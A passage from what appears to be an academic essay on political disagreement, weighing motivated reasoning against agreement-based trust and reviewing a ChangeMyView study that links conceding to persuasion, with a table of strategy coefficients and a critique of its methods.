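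More recent evidence on this point is mixed. If people reject opponents' messages to protect their political identity, those who care most about that identity should do so most. Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias*, tested this in two studies of why people find climate messages more persuasive when the source shares their politics. The effect did not consistently vary with how much people's political identity mattered to them, which is some evidence against a motivated explanation. But "oneness", a feeling of overlap between oneself and the source, did help to explain the effect. Feeling oneness with a source is different from judging that the source is more likely to be right, so the findings don't clearly support the argument for the trust rule either.

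Both processes probably operate, and the balance between them may depend on the subject. This is an objection to using Weatherall and O'Connor's model to argue that actual partisans reason without bias, but not to their claim about what factions *require*.

### Background assumptions and persuasion

The Bayesian models of linked beliefs also imply that people keep disagreeing because they interpret the same evidence through different background assumptions. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Danenberg, 67 percent of Americans said that partisans disagree over basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently. However, the survey measures only public opinion about the cause.

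Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, looked for the effect in actual arguments. They reason that if background assumptions divide people, a persuader should first find agreement on those assumptions and only then offer evidence. Suppose two people have credences of .8 and .2 that a source is reliable. Both would give a claim a credence of .9 if the source is reliable and .3 if it isn't. Both then get evidence that favors reliability by 2 to 1, and their credences in the claim end up .33 apart. If a concession had first raised the second person's trust from .2 to .5, the same evidence would have left them only .13 apart.

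Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 debates, containing 293,297 comments, from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind marks the reply that persuaded them. A language model labeled the strategies in each reply, and a statistical model then estimated how each strategy was associated with a change of mind. A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more changes of mind.

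| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +.07 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −.37 |
| Deflecting | −.48 |

In one debate, a poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one that paid less. A reply that began by attacking the poster's reasoning failed. A successful reply began by accepting that more money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that beyond this point enjoying the work matters more.

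The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the study can't show that concessions caused people to change their minds. Posters who are open to persuasion may attract friendlier replies, and people may concede more often on topics where minds change easily. Freeborn and colleagues did not control for topic or reply length. To account for the content of the conversation, they included a language model's forecast of whether the poster would be persuaded. But even after adjustment, the forecast's error score was .24, and always predicting 50 percent would score .25, so including it can't have controlled for much. They also don't specify whether the labeled replies include the poster's own. If they do, some of the "concessions" may be posters admitting they have changed their minds.

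The negative figure for logic and evidence should also be read with caution. The label may cover replies that only mention evidence, and people may turn to evidence when a discussion is already going badly. Freeborn and colleagues checked the labels by hand on only 200 replies. The forum's users, unlike most partisans, have also volunteered to have their views challenged.

Freeborn and colleagues apply their account to the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42 percent of Americans in a Marist poll were unsure whom to believe. Afterwards, 22 percent were unsure, while 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The example fits the theory, but we can't tell how far anyone moved without figures for each party from before the hearing. Also,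 in the simple network they use, where evidence affects the claim only through the source's reliability, both people always move in the same direction. Their disagreement can grow, but they can move in opposite directions only if their assumptions differ in some further way, as in the barometer example.

The trust rule also predicts that concessions should help. When someone concedes a point, the listener learns that the two of them disagree less than it seemed, and should give more weight to what that person reports next. So the ChangeMyView data can't distinguish linked beliefs from trust based on agreement. An experiment could do so by varying what the persuader concedes. If linked beliefs are responsible, a concession should help only if it bears on the disputed question. Under the trust rule, agreement on an unrelated topic should also help, so agreeing with someone about guns could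 make them easier to persuade about vaccines.
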